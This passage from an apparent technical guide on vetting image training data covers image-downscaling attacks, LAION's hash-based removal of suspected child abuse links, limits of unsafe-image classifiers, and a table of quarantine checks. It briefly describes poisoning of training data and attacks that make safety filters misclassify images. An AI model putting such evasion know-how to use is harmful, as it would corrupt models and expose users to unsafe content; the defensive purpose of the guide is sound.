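Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling, or else showing users the image the model will receive. A training pipeline can't easily avoid downscaling, but its re-encoded JPEGs already serve as the preview. Reviewers and filters should check those JPEGs, after any further resizing that the loader applies.

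### Known illegal images and unsafe-image classifiers

Some pictures must stay out of a corpus whatever their effect on the model. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION then checked the dataset against 16.2 million hashes of known images from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Stanford. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008. It did this without opening any of the pictures, using hashes of the original files that it had computed in 2023 to protect the dataset against poisoning.

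LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound because many of them were probably dead. The bound covers only material that its partners already knew about. New pictures aren't on any list, and resized or re-saved copies of known pictures no longer match the listed ones. Perceptual hashes can find such copies, but attackers can evade them.

The lists also matched different numbers of entries. The Canadian centre's 14 million hashes matched 1,129, so an operator using only that list would have missed about half of the 2,236. Stanford's 3,114 hashes matched 1,714.

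A classifier can flag images that aren't on any hash list, but it makes more mistakes. For the main research version of Re-LAION-5B, LAION also removed 65 million entries that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords. That is about 29,000 entries for every link that the hash lists had matched, though many of them may have been unwanted for other reasons. The threshold could also miss illegal material, since LAION's log includes 92 suspected samples with scores below 0.95. LAION concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough.

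Attackers can also target classifiers. In their second test, Carlini and colleagues made a safety filter reject harmless pictures. A similar attack might make a filter accept unsafe pictures, but they didn't test that.

### Adding picture checks to quarantine

Picture checks belong in the same quarantine as file checks, but they need different versions of the data:

| Check | What it examines | When to run it |
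|---|---|---|
| Known illegal images | Hash of the original file | Before decoding |
| Format and structure | Bytes of the original file | Before decoding |
| Unsafe-image classifier | Picture at the model's size | After re-encoding |
| Caption similarity | The same picture with its final caption | After captioning |
| Duplicates and corpus-wide filters | All held pictures and captions together | Before release |
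| Human review of a sample | Picture at the model's size, with its caption | Before release |

The first check has to use the original file because re-encoding changes the hash. LAION's partners supplied MD5 hashes, which an operator can't compare with a log that contains only SHA-256, so the downloader should compute both. Operators need legal advice before the crawl on how to handle a match, because keeping the file as evidence may be illegal.

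Classifiers and captioning models should receive only re-encoded images. The corpus-wide filters can run during the holding period, when the whole dataset is available for comparison.

Passing a format check is no evidence that an image would pass a picture check, or vice versa. The substituted picture in the OpenCLIP experiment could have passed every format check 1,000 times, and a crafted file with an ordinary picture and an accurate caption could pass every picture check. The release record should list the two results separately, with the version of each filter, so that the person approving a batch doesn't mistake a clean file scan for a check on how the pictures would affect the model.
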